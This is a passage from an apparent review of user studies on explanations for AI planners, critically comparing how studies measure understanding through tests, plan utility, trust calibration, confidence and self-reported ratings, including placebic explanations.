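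The 200 participants first had to make a plan that worked under the wrong instructions. Thirty failed this step and went no further, and the researchers excluded one more for failing attention checks. The remaining 169 learned that their instructions contained errors and received the corrections. One group got the corrections as text, while the other got a visual display of their own plan, with the faulty parts highlighted and an animated map of the trucks, airplanes and package. The display also included a text explanation, so the study compared text alone with text plus visuals.

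Participants then answered seven questions that tested whether they understood the explanation. The visual group got 5.40 right on average and the text group 4.76 (p = .022). Finally, everyone had to correct their original plan, this time without a button that checked it for them. In the visual group 60 of 86 people succeeded (70 per cent), compared with 52 of 83 in the text group (63 per cent), but the difference was not significant (p = .41). A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points worse for the visual group to 21 points better, so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

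Kumar and colleagues conclude that people understood explanations better with the visual display. That wording is fair, because the seven questions were about the explanation. But the paper doesn't include the questions or state whether the explanation stayed on the screen, so it isn't clear whether people could answer correctly just by rereading it. The paper also reports a sample of 193 for the significance test, although the analysis included only 169 people.

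The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results for the same person. Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but failed to correct their plan. Kumar and colleagues infer that these people made typing errors, and that the question score is therefore the more accurate measure of understanding, but they give no evidence of typing errors. The eleven may have understood the correction without seeing what it meant for their own plan, which questions about the explanation would not detect.

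They also expect the difference in corrected plans to become significant in a larger study if the proportions stay the same. That is true of almost any difference, however small, so it isn't evidence that this one is real.

### The quality of the person's own plan

A planner often can't achieve everything people want, so someone has to decide which goals to give up. If each goal is worth a known number of points, researchers can score the resulting plan by its utility, which is the total points for the goals it achieves.

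*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to take the children to a match (3 points), cook dinner (2 points) and go shopping (1 point). The match and dinner both take up the evening, so a plan can include only one of them, with or without shopping. The best plan combines the match and shopping, for 4 points. If the parent asks why the plan leaves out dinner, the system answers that dinner would mean giving up the match.

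In this example the match and dinner form a minimal unsolvable subset, which is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. Pairs like this are easy to spot and remember, but conflicts among three or more goals are much harder to see. For example, someone may want to take a friend to the sports center, a child to the music school and a grandmother to the supermarket, and have time for any two of these trips in an afternoon but not all three.

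Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested whether explanations of these conflicts help people choose goals. Their study was a much larger version of a six-person pilot by Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*. Participants picked goals to enforce, received a plan from the planner and repeated this with different selections for up to 30 minutes. They could earn a bonus of up to £2.50 for a plan with high utility. Half the participants could also ask why a plan left out a goal, or why no plan existed.

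The study used three tasks, each with two groups of 50 people, and many people did more than one task. Parent's Afternoon was about family errands, Transport was about delivering packages on limited fuel, and Rovers was about collecting and sending data on Mars. Each task had 13 to 15 goals, and the researchers designed most of the conflicts to involve more than two goals.

| Task | Number of conflicts | p after 9 minutes | p after 18 minutes | p after 30 minutes |
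|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 25 | .01 | .01 | .01 |
| Transport | 37 | .46 | .01 | .01 |
| Rovers | 102 | .16 | .65 | .88 |

The p values are for the difference in average utility between the two groups. People who were given explanations had higher average utility in all three tasks, and the difference was significant throughout Parent's Afternoon and in the second half of Transport. In Rovers they progressed faster at first, but the group without explanations caught up.

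Eifler and colleagues suggest that the Rovers task required more experience with the tool, and people who had already done another task tended to score higher on it than newcomers. But even among them, scores did not differ significantly between those with and without explanations.

People rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks. If the study had used only that rating, Rovers would have looked as successful as the other two tasks.

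The gains in utility are less certain because the researchers dropped anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question. People in the other group couldn't ask questions, so equally passive participants in that group were kept. This could make the explanation group look better even if the explanations had no effect. A fairer comparison would include everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they used the explanations.

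Eifler and colleagues take higher utility as a sign that people understood the planning task better. It may be, but people could also reach higher utility without understanding the task, by following an explanation that names the goals to give up. The researchers could have checked by removing the explanations and giving the same people new point values for the same goals. Those who had learned which goals conflict should still do well.

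Comments from the group without explanations suggest that utility can miss gaps in people's knowledge of basic rules. When the researchers asked this group what explanations they would have liked, 14 per cent of the answers were about such rules, for example whether a truck could go back the way it came. A person can reach a respectable score by trial and error without knowing this.

### Higher ratings, similar plans

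Fouilhé and colleagues used another version of the family task to compare two ways of presenting goal conflicts. In one group, 65 people chose from a fixed set of questions and received answers from templates. In the other, 66 people could type questions in their own words or click on suggested ones. A language model translated their questions for the planning software and put the software's answers into ordinary language. The task had 19 goals, with 224 conflicts between them, and the best possible plan was worth 27 points.

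Participants had 15 minutes. The language-model group reached an average utility of 20.8 and the template group 20.5. Standard deviations were above 4, and a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 points. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group found a plan worth 27 points. But the language-model group gave significantly higher ratings on both questions about whether the explanations had helped, which covered improving their plans and making the task less difficult.

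Fouilhé and colleagues still write that their study provides evidence of better performance with the language model, partly because the group using it tended to have higher utility after the same number of attempts, especially early on. This difference was not significant either, and it disappears when the groups are compared by time instead of attempts. They suggest that people made better use of each attempt but spent longer on it because they were talking to the system. Needing fewer attempts could be valuable when each new plan takes hours to compute, but people in this study had limited time, and the language model didn't help them reach a better plan sooner.

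Their other reason is that people in the language-model group who asked more questions reached higher utility (r = 0.33, p = .007), while the template group showed no significant relationship (r = −0.16). But people decided for themselves how much to ask, and someone who is keen on the task, or good at it, may both ask more questions and make better plans. The two groups also had nearly the same average utility, so if asking many questions gave people in the language-model group an advantage, those who asked few must have done correspondingly worse.

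The language model clearly made the explanations seem more helpful, but the study provides no good evidence that it led to better plans. A modest benefit is still possible, since the interval includes improvements of nearly 2 points.

The average score of 20.5 out of 27 is also hard to interpret. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every participant explanations, relying on the 2022 study to show that explanations were better than none. The paper also doesn't report what a simple strategy would score. In the 2022 study, 19 per cent of people's descriptions of their strategy mentioned starting with the most valuable goals. A program that does only this would be a useful baseline for utility, as chance level is for prediction. It might well fall short of the best plan here, because that plan leaves out one of the five most valuable goals.

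Another gap is that Fouilhé and colleagues only partly checked whether the explanations were accurate. Of the 100 user questions they checked, the software had interpreted 91 correctly. They didn't check whether the language model then summarized the conflicts correctly, which they considered outside the scope of the paper. People may therefore have rated some wrong explanations highly.

### Trust in a plan, and what the team achieves

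Language-model agents raise a different problem because their plans may be faulty. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now outdated. Participants saw the plan but no separate explanation of it. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, check and change each action as the agent worked, do both or do neither.

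After seeing the plan, people said yes or no to whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The researchers had rated every plan from 1 to 5. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. Three of the six original plans had a rating of 5. Calibrated trust averaged about 0.50 in all four groups.

Someone who trusted every plan would also score 0.50. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, between 3 and 21 per cent of people distrusted each faulty plan, and between 3 and 19 per cent distrusted each sound one. Both rates average about 13 per cent, so people were about as likely to distrust a sound plan as a faulty one (d′ was roughly zero).

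A study by He and colleagues reports that people calibrated their trust better when plans were good, with a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and calibrated trust. The correlation between plan quality and trust itself was only 0.06. We would expect both results if people trusted nearly every plan, since their trust would then be justified only when the plan was good.

The scoring is questionable too, because people were judging the outcome while the researchers scored them against the quality of the plan. These can differ a great deal, as two of the tasks show for people who could neither edit the plan nor check the actions:

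| Task | Plan rating | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes | How the study scored trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a credit card bill | 3 | 79 per cent | 78 per cent | Wrong |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 81 per cent | 6 per cent | Right |

The trip usually failed because the agent picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have seen in the plan. Crediting people for recognizing a good plan in those cases is reasonable, but then they should have been asked about the plan rather than whether it would lead to a correct outcome.

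The study measured team performance mainly by whether the person and the agent reached the correct result. They did so in 54 per cent of tasks when people could not intervene, 53 per cent when they could check actions, 47 per cent when they could edit plans and 56 per cent when they could do both. The overall differences were not significant. For the trip to Japan, however, checking actions raised the success rate from about 5 per cent to 22 or 23 per cent.

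Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Half of the plans already had the highest rating, so editing could lower their quality but not raise it. For the plan with the lowest rating, which combined two currency transactions into one step, editing raised the average from 2.0 to about 2.4. The measured benefit of letting people edit plans therefore depends partly on how many faulty plans a study includes.

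Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire, which included a scale for how understandable and predictable they found the agent. He et al. found no significant effect of editing plans or checking actions on these ratings, but people who took part in planning reported more mental effort and frustration.

In a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people judged a language model's plans more accurately when the model explained them, but their trust in the planner barely rose. When the model refined its plans, trust showed signs of rising, but people's judgements did not become more accurate. Measuring only trust would have made refinement look more promising than explanation.

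### Explanations that people write themselves

Another way to study understanding is to ask people for explanations. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people four planning problems, each with its best plan. They then added a constraint that made the plan worse or the problem impossible, and asked people to explain why. Each problem had two such constraints, so the study collected 160 explanations.

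In one problem, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The quickest route for a refrigerated truck goes to the grocer first and takes 25 minutes of driving. An unrefrigerated truck has to go to the butcher first, before the meat spoils, and that route takes 35 minutes. A participant might explain the extra 10 minutes by saying that the meat spoils.

The researchers could check such an answer by removing the factor that the person had named from both versions of the problem and comparing the best plans again:

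share explained = 1 − (difference that remains / original difference)

If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the 25-minute route and the difference would be 0, so spoiling accounts for all of the original difference. If removing a factor reduced the difference from 10 minutes to 4, that factor would account for 60 per cent of it. Removing an irrelevant factor would leave the difference unchanged.

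The 160 explanations cited 265 factors. Of these, 159 (60 per cent) fully accounted for the difference between the plans, 58 accounted for part of it and 48 were irrelevant. Many of the irrelevant ones came from a problem about a satellite that needed a second camera. People blamed the time it took to switch the camera on and calibrate it, but the satellite could do this while it was busy with something else. About three quarters of the explanations (123) gave a cause, while the rest only described how the plans differed.

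This study examined how people explain plans and didn't test any machine-generated explanations. It aimed to learn what automatic explanations should look like, and *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), by the same group, uses the results to guide a program's search for explanations. The study's method could also be used to test understanding. Unlike counting matches with an expert's explanation, it would expose false claims, because researchers can check each claim with the planner. They would still have to decide what each sentence refers to, which two people had to do by hand in this study.

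### What each study measured

| Study | Measure | Result | What remained unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krarup and colleagues (2021) | Satisfaction ratings | Median of 4 out of 5 with highlighted differences, 3 without | Tested understanding of any kind |
| Kumar and colleagues | Questions about the explanation, correction of a plan | 5.40 against 4.76 out of 7 in favor of pictures, no significant difference in corrected plans | How people would do with no explanation, or on a new task |
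| Eifler and colleagues | Utility of the person's plan, helpfulness ratings | Higher utility with explanations in two of three tasks, helpfulness about 6 out of 7 in all three | Whether people could still choose well once the explanations were gone |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Utility of the person's plan, helpfulness ratings | No significant difference in utility, higher ratings for the language model | Performance without explanations, accuracy of the language model's summaries |
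| He and colleagues | Trust compared with plan quality, correct results, questionnaires | People trusted faulty and sound plans about equally often | Whether people understood the plans they trusted |
| Krarup and colleagues (2026) | People's own explanations, checked with a planner | 60 per cent of the factors fully accounted for the difference | Whether any explanation from a machine helps |

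## Do people who say they understand score better on tests?

In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the group with the language model gave higher ratings, but its plans were about as good as the other group's. This comparison between groups doesn't show whether the individuals who found the explanations helpful were the ones who did well. Researchers would need a rating and a test score from each person to find that out.

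Planning researchers have often collected both test scores and self-reports but reported them separately. In the study of robot routes and outdated maps, Sreedharan and colleagues report that most participants judged the plans correctly and that most found the explanations easy to understand and useful. If "most" meant 70 per cent each time, the share of people in both groups could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. At 40 per cent, everyone who misjudged the plans would have found the explanations easy to understand and useful. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) likewise measured how often 14 people succeeded at a task with a robot and how they rated the robot. They preferred working with a planner designed to be predictable, but 14 people are too few to show whether those who succeeded more often gave higher ratings.

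### Three comparisons that can disagree

Researchers can compare ratings with scores across people, questions or explanations. Comparing across people shows whether those who rate their understanding highly also score well, which would help a manager decide which dispatchers need more training on the delivery robot. Comparing across questions shows whether a person is more confident about the answers they get right. Dispatchers for whom this is true could safely double-check only the routes they are unsure about. Comparing across explanations shows whether the one with better ratings also leads to better scores, which a designer needs to know when choosing between two explanations.

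These comparisons can give different results for the same data. Suppose six people learn about the delivery robot, three from a diagram and three from a friendly paragraph.

| Explanation | Ratings out of 5 | The same people's test scores out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Friendly paragraph | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |

Within each group, people with higher ratings have higher scores, with a correlation of 1. But the paragraph has a higher average rating (4 against 3) and a lower average score (4 against 7), so a designer who went by ratings would choose the wrong explanation. If a researcher pools all six people, the correlation is −0.05, which is close to zero. A report that "ratings did not correlate with accuracy" therefore means little unless the researchers specify what they compared.

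### Guessing a game agent's goal

Towers and colleagues collected enough data for all three comparisons in their goal-identification study. They trained agents to play the video game *Ms. Pacman* with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Each of the 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind by picking the agent's goal from the list, so guessing would get 25 per cent right.

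One explanation was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The other two covered only the agent's next action. One described it in words, and the other highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced it. After each set of four questions, people rated how easy it had been to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

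| Explanation | Right answers | Rated understanding (1 to 5) | Rated ease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0 per cent | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9 per cent | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Next action in words | 28.7 per cent | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Highlighted screen | 22.5 per cent | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Towers and colleagues conclude that rated understanding did not correlate with accuracy, but they don't give a coefficient. Across the four explanations, the averages in the table correlate at about 0.4. With only four explanations, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual significance threshold, so these averages are too few to show whether the two are linked.

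The video had the best score and the best ratings, so a designer who went by ratings would have made the right choice. The next-action description came a close second in the ratings, but people who saw it did little better than guessing. They may have been rating how well they understood the sentence, which was simple, rather than how much it told them about the agent's goal.

The reward forecast had the second-best score but the worst ratings. People who said it hadn't helped them much may have been right, because its score depended heavily on one goal. Only the agent that was trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could recognise that goal from the minus sign, and they identified it about half the time. On the other three goals they averaged about 30 per cent.

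### Calibrated confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Confidence is calibrated if it is high when a person is right and low when the person is wrong. The strictest check is to have people state their confidence as a probability. If a dispatcher is 80 per cent sure of each of 50 predictions about the delivery robot, about 40 of them should come true. Towers and colleagues instead used a scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident", which doesn't correspond to exact probabilities but can still show whether accuracy rises with confidence. The table combines the two lowest and the two highest levels because people rarely chose the extremes.

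| Explanation | Accuracy when unconfident | Accuracy when neutral | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 38 per cent of 37 answers | 49 per cent of 92 | 57 per cent of 271 |
| Forecast of rewards | 35 per cent of 88 | 33 per cent of 132 | 37 per cent of 180 |
| Next action in words | 33 per cent of 51 | 29 per cent of 129 | 28 per cent of 220 |
| Highlighted screen | 18 per cent of 97 | 25 per cent of 115 | 24 per cent of 188 |

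With the video, people were more often right when they were more confident. With the next-action description, only 20.8 per cent of their "very confident" answers were right, which Towers and colleagues interpret as accuracy falling as confidence rises. But that is 10 right answers out of 48, only two fewer than expected from guessing. Accuracy was nearly constant at the three middle confidence levels, at 29 to 30 per cent, and 5 of just 9 "very unconfident" answers were right. It is safer to conclude that people's confidence in these answers did not predict whether they were right.

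Confidence can be too high overall, and it can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gave every next-action answer a 29 per cent chance of being right would have had about the right level of confidence, but couldn't have told which answers to recheck. The participants had both problems. With this explanation, they were confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers, and 61 of those 220 were right. Even with the video, 40 per cent of the "very confident" answers were wrong. Confidence was similarly uninformative when people using the new interface accepted a web-browsing agent's answers.

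The study has several limits that its authors acknowledge. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, and some said that the task or the explanations confused them. Questions at the start checked that people understood the task, but there were no attention checks later. People who rushed would tend to score near chance and give arbitrary ratings, which could hide a real link between ratings and scores among those who took care. People who spent longer on the questions were somewhat more accurate (r = 0.325), which is consistent with some rushing. Time was also a better guide to a person's accuracy than their average confidence, which had only a very weak correlation with accuracy.

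### Five weeks with a patrol robot

In *Dynamics of Mental Models* (2025), Gebellí, Garell and colleagues followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked with a robot in a rehabilitation unit for mainly elderly patients. The robot patrolled the rooms and sent an alert to the staff's phones if it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. Staff filled in the same questionnaire before and after a tutorial and then weekly, though many missed some rounds because of holidays and changing shifts.

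The questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions about the robot, each with five options. After each answer, people rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were of it. Gebellí and colleagues treat these confidence ratings as self-reported understanding. As a check, they compared the average confidence rating with a general rating of how well people understood the robot, and the two correlated at 0.80. They converted both the confidence ratings and the test answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

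Nineteen people completed the questionnaire both before and after the tutorial, which covered the subject of two of the six questions.

| Features | Measure | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | Self-report | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Covered in the tutorial | Test | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Not covered | Self-report | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Not covered | Test | 0.24 | 0.30 |

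People's test scores and their confidence in their answers both rose clearly for the features that the tutorial covered. For the other features, people became more confident (p < .001), but their test scores did not improve significantly (p = .37). The tutorial seems to have made people feel that they understood parts of the robot that it didn't cover.

They still rated their understanding of those parts at about 3.5 out of 7 (a score of 0.41), which is below the middle of the scale. A significant rise in self-ratings and a non-significant rise in test scores don't prove that the two changed by different amounts, and with 19 people the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in test scores. The two questions on covered features, as printed, are nearly identical (both are about what happens when someone presses the "I handle it" button), so the evidence on those features is also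 narrow.

Self-report and test scores have different units, so subtracting one from the other (0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11 for uncovered features after the tutorial) does not measure overconfidence. Someone who knows nothing, guesses every answer and honestly gives the lowest rating would average 0.20 on the test and 0 on self-report, and so would look underconfident. Someone who always chose the middle rating would get 0.5 on self-report without claiming that half of their answers were right. Correcting the test scores for guessing would help only with the first problem. Gebellí and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly and rely on whether each one rises or falls.

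### More hours of use, more confidence and lower scores

Over the following weeks, staff could also learn from watching the robot, for example what it does after finding a closed door. At most two questions, on how the robot detects a standing person and how it detects a closed door, still covered things staff had no way to learn. If someone asked the app for an explanation relevant to one of these questions, the researchers reclassified that question as learnable for that person.

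Gebellí and colleagues used 67 questionnaires completed after the tutorials to check whether self-reported understanding and test scores each correlated with the hours a person had been logged in to the robot's app. For learnable features, self-reported understanding rose with hours (r = 0.62), but test scores showed only a weak, non-significant trend (r = 0.10). For unlearnable features, self-reported understanding also rose (r = 0.30), while test scores fell (r = −0.40).

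Gebellí and colleagues had not expected the fall. They suggest it happened because the robot worked in ways that weren't intuitive and nothing corrected people's assumptions. The reasons people gave for their answers offer some support, since they often said they had guessed even when they were moderately sure.

Research on everyday devices suggests another possible reason for the rise in confidence. In two experiments in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people rated their understanding of devices lower after seeing pictures of the internal parts or judging statements about how the devices worked. This suggests people normally rely on easier cues, such as knowing what a device is for. Staff who had worked with the patrol robot for weeks knew well what it was for. However, they answered a question about the robot just before giving each rating, which should have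 reminded them of what they didn't know.

The correlations are less certain than they look because the calculation treats repeated questionnaires from the same person as independent. At the opposite extreme, if repeated questionnaires added no information, there would be at most 31 independent observations. In that case, the correlation of 0.30 would have a p value of about .10, and the correlation of −0.40 a p value of about .03. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these extremes.

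These correlations also mix changes within each person with differences between people. If staff who were confident from the start used the app more, confidence would correlate with hours of use even if nobody's confidence changed. Measuring how each person's answers changed as their own hours increased would distinguish the two. A separate comparison of staff in their first week with staff who had worked alongside the robot for at least a month showed similar trends for unlearnable features, but none was significant.

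The study is therefore reasonable evidence that confidence can grow without knowledge. It doesn't report whether the staff who rated their understanding highest also scored best.

### A positive correlation and a negative one

One much larger study did find a positive correlation across people. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and most participants also saw one of seven kinds of explanation. Afterwards, everyone filled in the researchers' 30-question survey about the explanations. People with higher survey scores tended to get more questions right (a rank correlation of 0.15, p = .01).

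A correlation of 0.15 is small. The ratings account for about 2 per cent of the variation in how people ranked on the test (0.15 squared is about 0.02). A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.26, which allows for an almost zero or modest link, but not a strong one.

The test also measured whether people could answer questions about everyday life with the agent's advice, not whether they understood the agent. The advice was wrong on 5 of the 14 questions, and someone who ignored it could have got full marks. Participants read in the instructions that a different agent was advising them on each question, so they had no single agent to learn about.

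The scores could also have influenced the ratings. People saw the right answer and their running total after every question, and they filled in the survey at the end. Those who knew they had done well may have rated the explanations more generously.

Average ratings for the different kinds of explanation ranged from 145 out of 210 for a table of probabilities to 177 for a description of how the situation would have to change for another answer to become the most likely. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who received no explanations still gave an average rating of 158, well above the scale's midpoint of 120, so the survey probably also measures general approval of the agent.

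Gebellí and colleagues contrast this result with a later study by the same research group, in which the correlation was negative on average and varied with expertise. In that study, 81 neurology specialists and 284 members of the general public made decisions with a computer's recommendations. Performance got worse as neurology experience and perceived explainability increased (p = .02). High ratings may therefore have gone with poor decisions mainly among experienced neurologists, who would be the real users of a medical system.

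The two studies used the same seven kinds of explanation and a group given no explanation, and their general-public samples were almost the same size, so the studies may share participants. If they do, they are not independent evidence. Both scored how well people made decisions with advice, so neither the positive nor the negative correlation shows how self-reported understanding of the agent relates to tested understanding of it.

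### Four descriptions of the same driving policy

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested whether people could predict what a sequential agent would do. The agent was a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each of the 231 participants saw its policy in one of four forms: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with a better layout, or a short computer program. All four contained the same information.

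Participants watched four short clips and chose the car's next sequence of actions from five options. They then repeated the task with an explanation. People who had the tree got an estimated 1.3 or so more of the four predictions right than people who had the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those who had the original text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree.

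The conflict concerns usefulness, which was only one of five rating scales. People found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, and trust did not differ significantly between the four formats. None of the scales measured self-reported understanding. The usefulness statements covered whether the agent would be useful and would improve the person's effectiveness and performance. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe the result as a trade-off between preference and performance, but no participant saw two formats and chose between them.

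People could also consult the explanation while making their second set of predictions. This may have favored the tree, since people in the mushroom study did better with a tree in view than when working from memory.

The best format may also depend on the reader. People with little computing experience did relatively better with the simplified text than with the tree. Only 46 participants reported having any computing experience, so the tree's clear overall advantage is hard to explain unless it also helped inexperienced people, though less than it helped experienced ones.

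Tambwekar and Gombolay also combined accuracy and confidence into one score. Each right answer counts as +1 and each wrong answer as −1, multiplied by the person's confidence, which runs from 0.2 to 1:

score = sum of (confidence × result) with the explanation − sum of (confidence × result) without it

This penalizes people for being confidently wrong, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. Suppose someone gets three of the four answers right both before and after reading the explanation, but their confidence in every answer rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The first sum is 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 and the second is 1.6, so the score, which is the difference between them, is 0.8 even though the person's answers were no more accurate.

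The formula doesn't reward honest confidence either. A person who has a 60 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by claiming full confidence, but only 0.12 by stating 0.6. Anyone trying to maximize their score would claim full confidence whenever they were more likely to be right than wrong. A common alternative, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Its average penalty is smallest when people state the probability they actually believe. The choice of formula matters little for this study's main result, because the tree also did better when the researchers simply counted right answers.

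### How short tests hide a link

Many of these tests were very short, so a person's score depended heavily on luck. This matters because luck in the scores weakens any correlation with ratings. If a test and a rating both contain random error, the expected correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the rating)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For a test scored right or wrong, Kuder and Richardson's formula 21 gives a rough estimate:

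reliability = k / (k − 1) × [1 − M × (k − M) / (k × V)]

In this formula, k is the number of questions, M is the average number of right answers and V is the variance of people's scores. For the video in the *Ms. Pacman* study, k is 4. The published results imply that 9 people got no answers right, 24 got one, 23 got two, 33 got three and 11 got all four. M is therefore 2.13 and V is about 1.35, which gives a reliability of about 0.35. Roughly two thirds of the variation in scores was due to luck, including which questions each person received.

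Suppose the true correlation between understanding and self-report is 0.5, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.6. With a test reliability of 0.35, the study should find a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.35 × 0.6), or about 0.23. With 100 people, that is only just above the level needed for significance. A test with 20 similar questions would have a reliability of about 0.73, which raises the expected correlation to 0.33. Weak correlations in studies with short tests are therefore compatible with a moderate link. Ratings are still not a good substitute for a test, because a researcher who has only ratings has to use them with all their errors.

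Luck also affects comparisons across questions. On questions with four options, even a person who knows exactly when they are guessing will get a quarter of their guesses right, so some low-confidence answers will be correct. If that person answers only four questions, they may give just one or two answers at each confidence level, too few to tell whether their confidence is calibrated. Researchers can pool many people's answers, as the confidence table does, but the result then mixes each person's self-knowledge with differences in how confident people generally are.

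Individual luck affects comparisons between explanations less because each explanation's score is an average over many people. In small groups, though, luck can still change which explanation scores highest. The choice of questions can also change the ranking, as with the minus sign that gave away one of the four goals. Adding participants won't remove the effect of the questions or increase the number of explanations being compared.

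If nobody understands the agent, test scores differ only by luck, so there is no reason for people's ratings of their own understanding to correlate with them. This may have happened with the highlighted screen in the *Ms. Pacman* study, where people scored about as well as they would by guessing. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a longer test, in which people predicted 20 individual decisions by a simulated classifier. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. With the least correct explanations, most people scored close to chance.

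## Do ratings fall when an explanation is empty or wrong?

A correlation between ratings and test scores can be weak because the test was short, or strong because people already knew how well they had done. Researchers can test more clearly whether ratings track understanding by randomly assigning people to read a good or a bad explanation. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in what they read. If the bad explanation lowers test scores but not ratings, the ratings don't reflect a real difference in understanding.

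An empty explanation has the form of a reason but adds nothing to what people can already see in the plan. For example, the delivery robot might say, "I recharge after the first parcel because my plan includes a recharge at that point." Researchers call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo pill. An explanation can also be wrong. The rule of thumb "I recharge whenever I have less than half my battery" fits this morning's plan but isn't how the planner decides.

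### Empty explanations

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebic explanations on a financial choice. Americans can start drawing Social Security, their public pension, at any age from 62 to 70. Waiting raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years in which to collect it. The 189 participants had to choose the starting ages that would bring fictional people and couples the most money over their lifetimes.

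Everyone practiced on ten cases and saw the best filing ages after each answer. One group of 63 saw nothing else, a second also got placebic explanations, and a third got informative ones. For a single person who should wait until 70, the second group read that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, while the third read that the person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase their monthly payments. Participants then made 18 choices across ten new cases, with no explanations but a bonus for accuracy.

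| Average error per choice | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 years | 3.36 years | 2.95 years |
| Test | 2.87 years | 3.05 years | 2.52 years |

On the test, the informative group made smaller errors than the placebic group (p = .0025) but not clearly smaller errors than the group without explanations (p = .0733). It did, however, earn significantly higher bonuses than the group without explanations (p = .0362). The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so errors beyond that lowered it no further. The advantage of informative explanations over no explanation therefore depends on the scoring rule. Their advantage over placebic explanations is clear under both rules, so a good measure should detect it.

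Afterwards, people rated their agreement with three statements on each of three topics, on a seven-point scale.

| What people rated | Informative minus placebic, in standard deviations | p for a difference | p for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice round | 0.23 | .451 | .253 |
| The agent | 0.04 | .843 | .048 |
| How much the explanations helped | 0.30 | .091 | .416 |

None of the differences is significant, but that doesn't prove that the groups gave equal ratings. A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference. With few people and variable ratings, even a fair-sized difference may not produce surprising data. To support a claim of equality, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would call negligible and show that the data rule out anything larger. Shymanski and colleagues did this with an equivalence test, setting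 the limit at half a point. They could rule out a larger difference only for the ratings of the agent, and by a narrow margin.

Based on the published statistics, the informative group rated the explanations' helpfulness about 0.44 points higher than the placebic group did, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.07 to 0.96. This is compatible with no difference or with one of almost a full point. A study with 63 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. It would need about 175 per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

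The wording of the statements matters too. Two of the three statements about the agent were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, which has little to do with understanding. The helpfulness statements, such as whether the explanations helped people understand the scenarios better, come closest to self-reported understanding, and those ratings tended to be higher for the better explanations. The same two groups' test scores differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly twice the gap in those ratings. Shymanski and colleagues summarize their result by saying that people found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but their equivalence tests support this only for ratings of the agent.

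People who rated the explanations as more helpful also made smaller errors (r = −0.32). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that ratings follow people's performance rather than the quality of the explanation. But as in the study by Silva and colleagues, participants saw their results before they rated the explanations, so those who earned more money may have liked the explanations more for that reason.

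*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, tested placebic explanations on chess puzzles. People with informative explanations solved the puzzles better than people with placebic ones, but satisfaction and rated helpfulness didn't differ significantly. The paper concludes that an explanation's quality doesn't affect satisfaction as long as the explanation looks relevant, but a non-significant difference can't establish that.

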